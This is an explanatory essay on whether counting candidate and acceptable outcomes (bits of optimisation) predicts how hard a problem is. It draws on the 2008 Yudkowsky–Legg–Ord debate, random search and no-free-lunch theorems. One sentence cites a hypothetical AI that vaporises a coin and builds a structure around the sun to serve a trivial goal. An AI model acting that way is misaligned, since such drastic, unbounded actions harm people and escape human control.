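# Solution-space size as a measure of optimisation difficulty

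## What is counted, and what it is supposed to predict

Solution-space size is a count that people use to judge how hard an optimisation problem is. Solving such a problem means finding a good outcome among many possible ones, such as a school timetable without clashes or a winning move in chess. People count how many outcomes are possible and how many of those are good enough. If the good ones are very rare, the problem ought to be hard. Designers of tests for language models grade puzzles this way, and a definition of optimisation that has circulated since 2008 among people who think about artificial intelligence uses the same kind of count. But difficulty is the amount of work it takes to find a good outcome, and it is not obvious that this work increases as good outcomes become rarer.

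### The three numbers

The search space is the set of all N candidate outcomes, and the target is the set of K candidates that are good enough. The target fraction, K/N, is the chance that a candidate drawn uniformly at random is good enough.

Suppose a host is choosing which of Ann, Bob and Carol to invite, on three conditions: Ann or Bob must come, Bob and Carol must not both come, and Carol must come if Ann does. Each guest is in or out, so there are N = 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible guest lists. Two lists meet every condition (Ann with Carol, or Bob alone), so K = 2 and the target fraction is one quarter. This is a small case of satisfiability (SAT), the problem of setting yes/no variables so that every condition in a list holds. *Clustering of solutions in the random satisfiability problem* treats SAT as the archetype of a wider class, constraint satisfaction problems, in which each condition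 involves a few variables and rules out some combinations of their values.

The phrase "solution space" has two meanings in this literature, which the terms "search space" and "target" keep separate. *ZebraLogic* (2025), a set of logic-grid puzzles for testing language models, gives a "solution space" of (3!)⁴ = 1,296 for a three-by-four grid. This counts every way of filling in the grid, right or wrong, so it is N. Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, write "solution or search space" as though the terms were interchangeable. People who study SAT mostly use "solution space" to mean the target. In *Communities of solutions in single solution clusters of a random K-Satisfiability formula* (2009), for example, it consists of the settings that satisfy the formula. (The K in that title is the number of variables in each condition, not the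 K used here.) The host's puzzle therefore has a solution space of eight in the first usage and two in the second, and "a bigger solution space makes a problem harder" is a natural thought in the first usage but a very odd one in the second.

Solution spaces can also be miscounted. *LR^2Bench* (2025), another test for language models, rates its tasks by an upper bound on the "solution space", again in the sense of N. For a five-by-five crossword, it multiplies 26 letters by 25 squares to get 650. But each square can hold any letter independently of the others, so the number of fillings is 26 to the 25th power, about 2 × 10³⁵. The benchmark does use powers for one of its logic puzzles, giving (4!)⁵, or nearly 8 million. Its published figures therefore make the logic puzzle's space look far larger than the crossword's, when it is actually smaller by some 28 orders of magnitude.

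### Bits of optimisation

Most later discussion starts from a measure that the artificial intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Optimization* (2008). He measured an optimiser's power by how small a target it hits among all the possibilities. His example was a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange that many atoms would make a car, and even fewer would make one as good as a Corolla. He described planning in the same way, as "hitting tiny targets in a huge search space". Numbers of this size are easier to handle as logarithms.

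The recipe, which he restated that October in *Measuring Optimization Power*, needs a ranking of all the outcomes from worst to best. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one reached, including that one. This is K. Divide it by N, and take the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal:

bits of optimisation = log₂(N / K) = −log₂(K / N)

The 2023 post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example with eight possible outcomes, in which the optimiser gets the second best. Two of the eight outcomes, or one quarter, are at least that good, so the result is 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits, and the worst would have scored 0, since all eight outcomes are at least as good as the worst.

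In this version the target depends on the result, and a better outcome means a smaller K. When candidates either pass or fail, as guest lists do, the target is the same for every solver, so the number of bits measures the problem's difficulty as well as the solver's achievement.

Suppose a panel has 20 on/off switches and a lamp that lights at exactly one setting. N is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 and K is 1, so whoever lights the lamp has achieved 20 bits. This is close to the usual description of the measure. *How to measure optimisation power* quotes a definition from the wiki of the forum Less Wrong under which a one-in-a-million solution counts as 19.9 bits. Each extra switch doubles N and adds one bit, while each doubling of K, the number of settings that light the lamp, would remove one.

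| Problem | N | K | Target fraction | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second best of eight outcomes | 8 | 2 | 1 in 4 | 2 |
| 20 switches, 1,024 settings light the lamp | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| 20 switches, 1 setting lights the lamp | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 |
| 30 switches, 1,024 settings light the lamp | 1,073,741,824 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 |

The last two rows have the same target fraction, although one problem has a thousand times as many candidates and right answers as the other. The 30-switch panel would seem much harder to someone who reports only N and much easier to someone who reports only K.

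Counting assumes that every setting is equally likely to begin with. These starting probabilities are called the base distribution, and they need not be uniform. Say the previous user of the panel leaves each switch on nine times out of ten, independently of the rest. If the correct setting is "all on", the chance of finding the lamp already lit is 0.9²⁰, about 12 per cent, and the target is worth 3 bits. If the correct setting is "all off", the target is worth 66 bits, even though N and K have not changed. Yudkowsky allowed for this from the start. He used counting for the simple discrete case, and in general he asked for a "prior measure" giving the probabilities of outcomes when nothing is optimising. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses such a default distribution instead of counting. For a real problem, someone has to specify that distribution, and for a Corolla it is far from clear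 what it should be.

The word "power" in "optimisation power" can mislead, because the formula has no term for effort or time. A person who lights the lamp with a lucky first guess scores the same 20 bits as one who works at it for a week. When a commenter raised a similar point in 2008, Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the size of the target, not the effort needed to reach it, but the argument continued. Dovetail, a research group that studies agents, uses "optimization power" only for optimisation per unit of time, and warns that the terminology is not yet settled.

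### Searching, and what it costs

Search cost is the number of candidates tried, or of computing steps used, to find the target. If a thief opens a suitcase lock on the 212th combination, the search cost is 212 tries. The two counts can differ greatly. A solver that computes for an hour and then finds the target on its first try has tried one candidate but used many computing steps.

In black-box search, the solver learns only by trying candidates and seeing their scores, as when someone types guesses into a password box. Alpcan and colleagues contrast this with "open-box" problems, where the solver knows the function to be maximised and can use its properties. In one of their examples, the task is to find the largest value of 3x² + x for x between −1 and 1, to a precision of 0.001. Someone who can only try values of x, and assumes nothing about how the scores behave, has to search a grid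 of about 2,000 points, or 11 bits. Someone who knows the formula and some calculus only has to compare three points, the two ends and the place where the slope is zero, to find that x = 1 is best. N and the target are the same for both solvers, but the second has far less work to do.

The second searcher exploits structure, which is any regularity that lets a searcher learn, from one candidate or from the problem statement, where better candidates lie. In *Human Problem Solving* (1971), Simon and Newell described structure as "the antithesis of randomness", something that lets a solver predict unvisited parts of a space from the parts already seen. A good combination safe has no such structure, because a wrong combination gives no hint about the right one.

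Their main example of the opposite is a sum in which letters stand for digits, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, with the hint that D is 5. Nine letters remain for nine digits, which makes 9! = 362,880 assignments. Only one is correct, so identifying it takes about 18.5 bits, not much less than for the switch panel. Simon and Newell estimated that a person who tested five assignments a minute would need a month, but noted that many people finish in ten minutes or less. They can do so because arithmetic rules out most of the assignments. The right-hand column reads 5 + 5 = T, so T is 0 with 1 to carry, which eliminates eight ninths of the assignments before the solver has tried any.

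Local search repeatedly makes a small change to the current candidate, usually keeping improvements, like a walker in fog who steps uphill. Simon and Newell pointed out that the walker's time depends on the height and steepness of the hill, not on its area. The walker is doing black-box search, since he knows only the heights of places where he has already stood. Black-box search can therefore still exploit structure, provided that the scores carry some.

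The panel can have only the lamp, or it can have an added dial that shows after every try how many of the 20 switches are correct. With the dial, a local searcher can flip one switch at a time and keep each flip that raises the reading. In both versions, N is 1,048,576, K is 1, and lighting the lamp is worth 20 bits.

### Does the count predict the cost?

The first claim to test is that problems with the same N and the same K are about equally hard to solve. The second, weaker claim is that problems with a smaller target fraction are usually harder. The second could hold well enough to be useful even if the first fails badly, just as a person's height helps predict their weight, though not accurately.

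Both claims also need to specify a solver. The effort needed to solve a problem may differ between the best possible method, a particular program and a person working by hand, and a count that tracks one of these need not track the others. The range of problems also matters. *ZebraLogic* reports that the accuracy of language models falls as the search space of its puzzles grows, but its puzzles are all of one type, and larger grids differ from smaller ones in more than N. This trend is therefore weak evidence about how the difficulty of a crossword compares with that of a timetable.

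Specialists in constraint satisfaction distinguish between whether solutions exist and whether they can be found. Achlioptas and Ricci-Tersenghi, in *On the Solution-Space Geometry of Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, observed that as conditions are added to problems such as random SAT, the known fast algorithms stop finding solutions well before none are left. Twenty years later, *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) still treats "do solutions exist?" and "can an efficient algorithm find them?" as different questions, and says that for many such problems the answer to the second is closely tied to how the solutions are arranged. K alone does not measure arrangement. Simon and Newell went further, at least for human solvers, and called differences in size "usually irrelevant to problem difficulty".

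Suppose that computers at a given price try twice as many candidates every two years. If the work required rises in proportion to N/K, each extra bit takes one more doubling, so a forecaster would put a problem 20 bits beyond today's reach 40 years away. If the problem turns out to have something like the dial on the panel, that forecast may be wrong by most of those 40 years, and the forecaster could not have known this from the count.

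The same applies to rating a solver. Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used, so that intelligence becomes efficient optimisation. Bits have an advantage over success rates here. In an example from *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026), a component raises a system's chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰. Both values look like zero on a plot of success rates, but the component adds 90 bits. The probability here is the system's own chance of success, not that of a uniform draw. The paper restricts adding such bits to a single task and protocol, with the components added in a fixed order, and recommends that comparisons across tasks also report the distribution, the budget and the standard of observation. That caution is sensible, because a solver that lights the lamp with the help of the dial and one that lights it without the dial both score 20 bits, and dividing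 by resources will not separate them either if they used equal resources.

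## The 2008 dispute over counting outcomes

The objection that a count ignores structure is as old as the measure. Commenters raised it under Yudkowsky's post of 13 September 2008 and again under two posts he wrote in the last week of October. They argued from made-up problems, without running experiments or proving theorems. A single clear example of this kind can refute the claim that problems with equal counts are about equally hard. A handful of examples does little to undermine the weaker claim, that rarer targets are usually harder to hit, because it allows for exceptions.

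### The Corolla and the rabbit

Yudkowsky expected readers to ask what he meant by "intelligence", and he wanted to define it by its results instead of its machinery. He imagined drawing one random arrangement of a Toyota Corolla's atoms every Planck interval (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds). It would take many times the age of the universe to produce a wheeled wagon, let alone an engine. Even among arrangements that can drive, few work as well as the Corolla. The parts of its air conditioner can be put back together in thousands of ways, for example, and nearly all of them leave the air conditioning broken. The Corolla is not the best car that its atoms could make, but its designers still hit a minute target, and he wanted to quantify that achievement.

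*Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, posted on 29 October 2008, rejects IQ tests as a measure of intelligence because they take humans as the standard, which is like rating the Wright brothers' aeroplane on a test designed around the average pigeon. It also rejects the average utility of the outcomes a mind reaches, because multiplying all the utilities by five changes the average without changing what the mind wants. Measuring the rarity of outcomes avoids this problem. Nobody can say whether 80 units of one mind's satisfaction are better than 40 units of another's, but it is possible in principle to ask how rare each outcome is among all the possible ones.

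This is a decent case for using counts to compare what different minds achieve, but not for inferring a problem's difficulty from the count. The September post contains a good argument against that inference, and Yudkowsky's critics made much the same argument against his own measure. When Yudkowsky gave talks on the subject, someone usually said that he sounded like a creationist, who argues that atoms shaken in a box would never fall out as a rabbit. He agreed that shaking would never produce a rabbit, but said the creationist forgets that natural selection keeps the lucky changes and builds on them for billions of years. So we can infer from the rarity of rabbits that random shaking would fail, but not how long some other process would take.

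### Easy needles in enormous haystacks

The most persistent of them was the AI researcher Shane Legg. A year earlier, in *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) had extracted the essential features of experts' informal definitions of human intelligence and turned them into a formal measure of intelligence for machines.

Legg's objection had two halves. Even a minute target in a vast space takes hardly any effort to hit if the scores are laid out simply, for example if they rise smoothly towards the best point from everywhere. And a searcher may have almost no hope of hitting a larger target in a smaller space if the scores give few clues, or if they mislead, so that following the slope leads away from the target. When Yudkowsky's first answer did not satisfy him, Legg added that only a strong believer in the no-free-lunch theorem could deny this. (Roughly, the theorem says that no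 search method beats any other when one averages over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates.)

Phil Goetz, another commenter, illustrated the first half with the problem of finding the vector x that maximises y = −|x|, where |x| is the length of x. Suppose x has ten coordinates, each a whole number from −500 to 500. There are then 1,001¹⁰ candidates, about 10³⁰, and only the all-zero vector has length zero. Finding it is worth almost 100 bits. With a thousand coordinates it is worth almost 10,000 bits, and the answer is still all zeros. Goetz said that the problem gets no harder as the space grows, whether one measures difficulty, power or intelligence. That is a slight exaggeration, since a thousand zeros take longer to write than ten, and a searcher working by trial would have more coordinates to adjust. But this work grows roughly in proportion to the number of coordinates,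 while each extra coordinate multiplies N by 1,001.

Legg gave no example of the second half, but encryption is one. A 128-bit key is one of 2¹²⁸ possible strings, so finding it scores 128 bits, slightly more than a hundredth of the score for Goetz's thousand zeros. A machine testing a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Nobody has published a much faster method for a well-designed cipher.

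Tim Tyler objected to the word "power" for a formula that leaves out trials, time and resources. He pointed out that the "best" algorithm under such a formula is usually exhaustive search, which always gets the top score because it tries everything. He thought "factor" a better name for a quantity that seemed to depend mostly on the size of the space.

In October, under *Measuring Optimization Power*, Tyler added that people often have no natural boundary for the space. If someone wants a short program that prints the human genome, he said, it probably makes no difference to the work whether they search the programs smaller than one gigabyte or those smaller than ten. The first set contains about 2 to the power of 8 billion programs and the second about 2 to the power of 80 billion. The programs that print the genome and are at least as short as the one found are the same in both sets, so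 K does not change and the larger space raises the score by 72 billion bits.

The dispute resumed in 2012 in the comments under *How to measure optimisation power*, where one participant told Tyler that the measure already accounts implicitly for the resources used, because an AI that spends all its time calculating and never achieves anything scores zero. This argument has some merit. Trying all the settings of a panel with 20 switches takes twelve days at one setting a second, so someone who has only an afternoon will probably fail to light the lamp and score zero. But the score then depends on the solver's deadline, and it still does not separate a quick solver from a slow one if both meet that deadline.

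### Ord's two files

The philosopher Toby Ord complained that he could not tell exactly what the measure was, because Yudkowsky had given no precise examples. So he offered a pair himself, first under *Measuring Optimization Power* and then again under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. Each problem asks for a file of 10 million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. In the second, the file has to sound like a nice song when a computer plays it as an MP3. (At a common quality setting, 10 million digits hold a little over a minute of music.)

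The search space is the same for both, 2 to the power of 10 million, a number that takes about three million decimal digits to write. Exactly two files solve the first problem, the one that runs 010101… and the one that runs 101010…. Ord called them "all 1s" and "all 0s", which is a slip, since those files break the rule at every step, but it doesn't affect the count. With K = 2, the bits of optimisation come to

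log₂(2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ / 2) = 10,000,000 − 1 = 9,999,999.

Reading the file from left to right gives the same figure. The first digit can take either value, and each of the remaining 9,999,999 must differ from the one before it, which halves the number of possible files each time.

Nobody knows K for the song. It is certainly more than two, since most people can name more than two songs they like. Ord said that the set of solutions was "millions of times wider". A factor of a million would take only 20 bits off the score, leaving 9,999,979. The real factor is presumably far larger. Whatever the factor, the song scores fewer bits than the alternating file.

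Yet the alternating file is much easier to make. In Python, `print("01"*5000000)` writes it in a moment, while a program that composes a pleasant minute of music needs much more code and computing. The problem with the smaller target is therefore the easier of Ord's pair, which is the opposite of what the counts suggest.

Ord then asked about a second comparison, which is less often quoted but cleaner. In this one, the file must encode the solution to a large travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Exactly two files will do, because the salesman can drive the same loop in either direction. Ord first wrote that this file would have 100 million digits, but his follow-up gave both problems 9,999,999 bits, so he must have meant 10 million. N and K are then the same for the alternating file and the route, even though a single line of code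 can produce the alternating file and a large computer may be unable to find the route.

### What Yudkowsky said in reply

Yudkowsky did not dispute the arithmetic. He told Legg that people were confusing three things: a problem's difficulty, meaning the mental effort it seems to need; the optimisation power that goes into solving it; and the intelligence used to solve it. Breathing feels effortless, but part of the brain constantly steers the body's chemistry into a narrow range. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, worked hard once and could then win games by pressing a button, but those later games still took optimisation. Yudkowsky thought one should compare Kasparov with Deep Blue, which played the games, and not with its programmers.

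On this view, the figure of 9,999,999 bits correctly reflects how few files are like the alternating file. The file was easy to make, but that is a separate fact. This answers anyone who thought the measure was supposed to track effort, but it is less convincing as an account of what the critics meant by difficulty. Tyler was asking about the number of trials, which can be counted without asking how anyone feels.

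He next argued that ease depends on who is searching. A mind unable to see the pattern in Ord's first file might struggle over every digit, yet find it very easy to sing MP3s. A commenter, David, had suggested that an optimiser that finds the highest peak in a range of hills is more powerful than one that climbs a single hill, even if the landscapes are the same size and the summits equally rare. Yudkowsky replied that the hills depend partly on the optimiser, because two designs that look like neighbours to a human engineer may not be neighbours for natural selection, which moves by small changes to DNA.

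He also mentioned a program that plays provably correct checkers from the opening position. By his critics' reasoning, he said, playing checkers now requires no optimisation power, because a machine can solve the game as mechanically as water runs downhill. This is a good reply to someone who says a solved problem was never hard, but I doubt Legg or Ord would have said that. A checkers program and a program for alternating digits are both mechanical, but they use very different amounts of computing.

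The point about searchers is correct but limited. Someone with a music collection can solve Ord's second problem in a second by copying a file, because a musician has already done the work. But reversing the two problems' order of difficulty is harder than Yudkowsky's example of a singing mind suggests. Any mind that finds songs easy must contain a lot of knowledge about what people like to hear, while a mind needs to know almost nothing to write 0 after 1 and 1 after 0.

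His third reply made the strongest case for the count. Suppose the solver can only submit random files to a black box, which accepts or rejects them. Then the alternating file is harder to find, because the box accepts fewer files. He concluded that anyone who calls it easier can't be measuring "the raw difficulty of optimization". He was right about the black box, although both searches would be hopeless in practice. But by using the phrase "raw difficulty", he conceded more than he may have intended. He was treating the count as a measure of difficulty after all, for a searcher who knows nothing about the goal and learns nothing from failure, whereas Ord's solver had been told the goal in plain words.

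Finally, Yudkowsky accepted that "some search spaces are just easier to search than others", and proposed to account for this by asking how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches the space. He did not think that a space has any absolute ease, apart from how easy it is to search by random selection. Natural selection moves down a smooth slope in small steps, while a human who knows some calculus jumps straight to the bottom, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to treat the effort either one needs as the slope's inherent difficulty.

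We can try moving up a level with Ord's examples. The Python line above has 19 characters. At eight binary digits per character, it is one of 2¹⁵² possible texts, so finding it by random typing counts as at most 152 bits of optimisation, compared with 9,999,999 bits for the file it prints. Nobody knows how to specify a typical song in anything like 152 bits, so this second count correctly ranks the song above the alternating file.

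Counting programs instead of outcomes works badly for the route problem because it still leaves out running time, which was Tyler's original complaint. A program that lists every possible round trip and keeps the shortest is also short, perhaps a few hundred characters, so it appears early in any list of programs ordered by length. But with 60 cities, it would have to go through about 7 × 10⁷⁹ trips.

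### Graded answers and sorted lists

The commenter replied to the black-box argument in the same thread. They agreed that the smaller target is harder to hit if the box reports only good or bad, but said that this was no longer the problem Ord had set. If the box instead scores attempts on a scale from bad to good, a searcher can learn from each one, and the alternating file is again much easier to find than the song.

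The alternating file is easy to find by black-box search if the mark is the number of digits before the first repeat. A searcher who doesn't know the rule can change the next digit whenever the mark stops rising, and so work through the file from left to right. A mark for how nice a file sounds is much less helpful at the start, because almost every random file is noise and gets the same bottom mark. But this depends on how the marks are given. If the box gave the number of digits that matched one particular song, it would work like the dial on the switch panel and make that song easy to find too. So even in black-box search, the count measures difficulty only if the box also gives almost no information.

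Another commenter, Andy the Programmer, defended comparing sizes by proposing a change of coordinates. He wrote under Yudkowsky's first post that some transformation would surely turn Legg's hard space into an easy one, and that the two targets could then be compared fairly. Legg agreed that such a transformation always exists, since sorting all the outcomes from best to worst puts the optimum first. But whoever did the sorting has already solved the problem, so the sorted version no longer tests the optimiser.

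I think this is the most concise argument in the exchange, and it proves slightly more than Legg used it for. Sorting a list neither adds nor removes items, so N and K do not change, but the work of finding the best item falls from a long search to a glance. No formula that contains only N and K can give the amount of work in both cases.

Yudkowsky, arguing the other side, came close to the same conclusion. He compared search to looking for lost keys. People look first where they think the keys are likely to be, so their search order acts like a base distribution with most of the probability on the first few places. People call a solution obvious when it has a high probability under that distribution. He wrote that one could measure the target against such a distribution instead of a uniform one, "but at that point you're bringing your own intelligence into the problem". Legg thought the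 intelligence went into sorting the list and Yudkowsky thought it went into choosing the probabilities, but their disagreement was about whether a measure of optimisation should leave it out.

### Power and effort

Bits of optimisation fail as a measure of difficulty. Ord's route and his alternating file have the same counts but require vastly different amounts of work, and his song shows that the measure can even rank a harder task below an easier one. Yudkowsky says he never meant the number to measure difficulty, and his replies to Legg and David support this, except for the remark about raw difficulty. The thread could not settle whether rare targets are harder in most cases, because Goetz and Ord chose their problems for being extreme and nobody looked at a fair sample of ordinary ones.

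Legg also objected to the September post's use of bits "to quantify the power of a mind". If bits measure this, he wrote, something with a very high score should be a powerful mind, yet a very simple program on modest hardware gets a massive score on problems like Goetz's. The distinction between difficulty and power does not answer this objection. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains partly answers it, since a program that can only print zeros has one domain, but the definition does not justify calling the raw score the power of a mind.

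Later comments under *Measuring Optimization Power* raised the same problem. If someone tells the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account, he has more optimisation power than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. The opposite case is an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads. It could vaporise the coin and build a structure around the sun to keep checking that the coin is gone, and still score no more than one bit.

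The count still has a use that has little to do with how much work an outcome takes. Yudkowsky also described the number as the surprise one would feel at an outcome if there were no optimiser. Someone who found a file of 10 million alternating digits would be right to rule out coin tosses, even if the file took little work to produce. But they could not conclude from this that a mind had wanted the file. Yudkowsky said that a coin that always lands heads can be explained without wishes, and the same is true of a file that a one-line loop can print.

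Tyler ended one of his comments by asking whether the measure was useful. Much later, a reader returned to the post, answered yes, and admitted to having thought sloppily for years about the difference between power and effort. On this account, power is what an observer sees when minds change the world, without looking into how they search. Effort is closer to what computer scientists study when they ask how long an algorithm takes, roughly the number of rounds of search multiplied by the computation in each round. Effort depends heavily on the choice of searcher. The alternating file, for example, takes 9,999,999 bits of power but hardly any effort.

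The same reader noted that people often call effort "optimization pressure", but the vocabulary never settled. Another commenter used "pressure" for the bits themselves. He imagined a robot that solves a puzzle with eight positions, which is worth 3 bits. If the robot solves the puzzle again, the total is 6 bits, because the two puzzles together have 64 positions. He found it odd that a machine should become more powerful by doing the same job twice. He suggested "optimization pressure exerted" for the running total and "power" for the number of bits expected from a single attempt, neither of which counts the robot's moves.

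## Search without structure: where the count gives the cost exactly

The two sides in 2008 agreed about one case, in which a searcher can only submit random candidates to a box that returns yes or no. A smaller target then takes longer to hit, and the count gives the average number of tries as well as ranking problems by difficulty.

### The average number of tries

Take the panel of 20 switches again, with a lamp that lights at one setting and no dial. Someone sets the switches by tossing coins, looks at the lamp and tosses again, keeping no record of earlier settings. Each try succeeds with probability p = K/N. Let E be the average number of tries. The searcher always makes the first try. With probability 1 − p it fails, which leaves them where they started, with another E tries to go on average. So

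E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p = N/K.

For the panel this is 1,048,576 tries. A target worth b bits therefore takes 2ᵇ tries on average.

A searcher who keeps a list and never repeats a setting does better. Imagine the N candidates as a shuffled pack of cards, with K good cards among N − K bad ones. The good cards split the bad ones into K + 1 groups: one before the first good card, one after the last, and the rest in between. Shuffling favours none of these groups, so each has (N − K)/(K + 1) cards on average. The searcher turns over the whole first group and then one good card, which makes

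(N − K)/(K + 1) + 1 = (N + 1)/(K + 1) tries.

For the panel, that is about 524,288 tries. The list halves the average number of tries here, but it saves almost nothing when many settings are right. If 1,024 settings light the lamp, the average is 1,024 tries without the list and 1,023 with it. The list never reduces the average by more than a factor of two, or one bit.

The average number of tries therefore depends on the target fraction and hardly at all on N. Coin-tossers need an average of 1,048,576 tries for both the 30-switch panel with 1,024 right settings and the 20-switch panel with one. Searchers with lists average 1,047,553 for the larger panel and 524,288 for the smaller.

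These are averages, and individual searches vary a lot. A search that makes independent random guesses has a 37 per cent chance of not having found a solution after N/K tries, and a 5 per cent chance after three times as many.

### Fifty-nine random trials

If K of the N candidates are acceptable, the chance of at least one hit in T random tries is 1 − (1 − K/N)ᵀ. When any candidate in the best 5 per cent is acceptable, each try misses with probability 0.95. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, 59 tries give a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit. For the best 1 per cent, the same chance takes 299 tries. Both numbers are the same whether the space has ten thousand candidates or 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

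Machine-learning researchers use random search to choose hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training a model, such as the size of each update. The usual method had been grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each setting. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, compared the two on eight image-classification tasks. An earlier study had tuned neural networks for these tasks with grids of about 100 trials on average. Random searches of 8 trials over seven hyperparameters matched or beat the grids.

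Bergstra and Bengio's explanation is that only one to four of the seven hyperparameters matter for any one task, and that these differ from task to task. A setting that makes no difference and has ten possible values multiplies both N and K by ten, so random search needs no more trials. A grid that includes all ten values becomes ten times larger. When Bergstra and Bengio also let random search choose how to preprocess the images, it needed 32 trials instead of 8 to beat the grids consistently. They attribute this to the many harmful ways of preprocessing the data. The larger space required more trials because a smaller share of its candidates were good.

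They also used the number of trials needed to estimate the size of the best region. On the easiest task, experiments with 4 or 8 trials often did as well as much larger ones, so they inferred that this region filled roughly a quarter or an eighth of the space. People can rarely count K directly in a problem like this, but they can estimate the target fraction by sampling if it is not too small.

Random search did less well on deep belief networks, an older type of layered model with up to 32 hyperparameters. Experts had tuned the three-layer version using a mixture of grids and judgement, with 41 trials on average. Compared with their results, 128 random trials found a better model on one task, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. Bergstra's *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* reported that methods using earlier results to choose the next trial did significantly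 better on the hardest of these tasks. The scores on those tasks evidently had some structure, and the formula gives only the number of trials needed by a search that ignores it.

The 59-trial rule is also limited because a candidate in the best 5 per cent may still be poor. If 1,000 cities lie at random in a square, a typical random round trip is more than twenty times as long as the shortest one, and nearly all of the best 5 per cent of trips are about as long. The rule is useful for hyperparameters because good settings are fairly common.

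### The no-free-lunch theorem

Averaged over all possible problems, no search method beats random sampling without repeats. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved this in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* for finite search spaces with a finite set of possible scores. In their theorem, a problem is any assignment of scores to candidates, and a method is any rule for choosing the next untried candidate from the results so far. If every assignment counts equally, all methods have the same average performance by any measure that depends only on the scores of the candidates tried. A hill-climber, which uses earlier scores to choose the next candidate, therefore has no advantage on average, and a method that always walks downhill finds high scores as quickly as one that walks uphill.

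A panel with two switches is small enough to check by hand. It has four settings, so there are four possible panels on which exactly one setting lights the lamp. Whatever order a searcher tries the settings in, the lamp lights on the first try for one of these panels, the second for another, the third for another, and the fourth for the last. The average over the four panels is 2.5 tries, which agrees with (4 + 1)/(1 + 1).

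Richer scores do not help. Suppose a hill-climber has tried a hundred candidates and seen the scores rise steadily in one direction. For every problem in which the next candidate in that direction scores higher still, the list of all possible problems also includes every version with the same first hundred scores and the remaining ones shuffled. The trend is therefore no evidence about the next score. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) notes that this holds even if the searcher knows how many of the untested candidates have each score.

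The argument needs only the shuffles of a problem's scores, not every possible problem. A set of problems is closed under permutation if reassigning any problem's scores among the candidates, in any way, always gives a problem in the set. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that all methods tie on a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation. For problems with K optimal candidates, Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the common average as (N + 1)/(K + 1), the same figure as for the shuffled pack. So without a dial or any hint about the right setting, no black-box strategy for the 20-switch panel can average fewer than 524,288 tries.

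These results count only distinct candidates. Many real programs keep no record of what they have tried, so they waste evaluations on repeats. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that this revisiting breaks the condition under which all methods perform equally on average. Methods that revisit candidates can therefore differ in the average number of evaluations they need, even when the scores give no guidance about what to try next.

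### Why real problems rarely qualify

Few sets of problems are closed under permutation. On a panel with three switches there are 8 settings and 2⁸ = 256 ways of deciding which of them light the lamp. One can make about 10⁷⁷ different sets out of these 256 panels. A closed set that includes one panel with, say, two right settings must include all of them, so choosing a closed set comes down to nine yes/no choices, one for each possible number of right settings from 0 to 8. That leaves 2⁹ − 1 = 511 closed sets, leaving out the empty one, or about 4 in 10⁷⁵. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, proved the general formula. (They print a fraction below 10⁻¹⁷⁰ for this example, which does not follow from it.)

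This is a weak argument about real problems, because nobody picks them by drawing sets at random. Igel and Toussaint recognised this and added a better argument. In most practical problems some candidates are neighbours, and neighbours' scores can differ only by a limited amount. Moving one lesson in a school timetable can add or remove only a few clashes, while the best and worst timetables may differ by hundreds. Shuffling the scores freely would put some of the best timetables next to some of the worst. No real timetable problem is like that, so the set of real problems is not closed under shuffling, and some methods must do better on it than others.

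The theorem does not show which methods those are, or how much better they do. Igel and Toussaint describe a violated condition as offering the possibility of a "free appetizer" instead of a free lunch. Wolpert and Macready stressed that the existence of structure does not justify choosing any particular method, and that the person choosing has to know what the structure is and build it into the search. A hill-climber may do worse than chance on a problem with misleading slopes.

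Igel and Toussaint proved that when problems have unequal probabilities, all search methods perform equally well on average only if any two problems that are shuffles of each other are equally likely. If the last user of the panel tended to leave switches on, a searcher who starts near "all on" has an advantage. Legg said that only a strong believer in the no-free-lunch theorem could deny his objection to the count. He was right that applying the theorem to ordinary problems requires a very strong assumption about how those problems arise.

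### Easy problems and lucky matches

A problem drawn at random from all possible problems would usually be easy, meaning that a good answer would turn up quickly. *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function* (English, 2000) proved this by considering how far a complete table of candidates and scores can be compressed. Almost no table shrinks by more than a tiny fraction of its length, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long tables. A table that hardly compresses has to look random, with about half of its scores in the better half of the possible range, about a quarter in the best quarter, and both groups spread evenly through the table.

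English gives the example of a search with a million tries among 2³² candidates, about 4.3 billion. Only 4.5 in 100,000 possible search orders fail to find a candidate ranked in the best 1 in 100,000. (The paper calls this a one-in-ten-thousand value, but its figures are for one in 100,000.) This is the same calculation as the 59-trial rule, and it applies to any table, random or not. In a random table, a high rank also means a high score because the scores fill their range evenly, but this does not hold for the salesman's routes.

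Finding the single best candidate in a random table still means checking half the space on average. English identifies the "needle in a haystack", where one candidate has a good score and all the others have the same bad one, as the hardest kind of problem. Needles are extremely rare among all possible tables, and they compress very well because describing one only requires giving the needle's position. People often want to solve problems of this sort, such as opening a combination lock, so it doesn't help them much that the typical table is easy.

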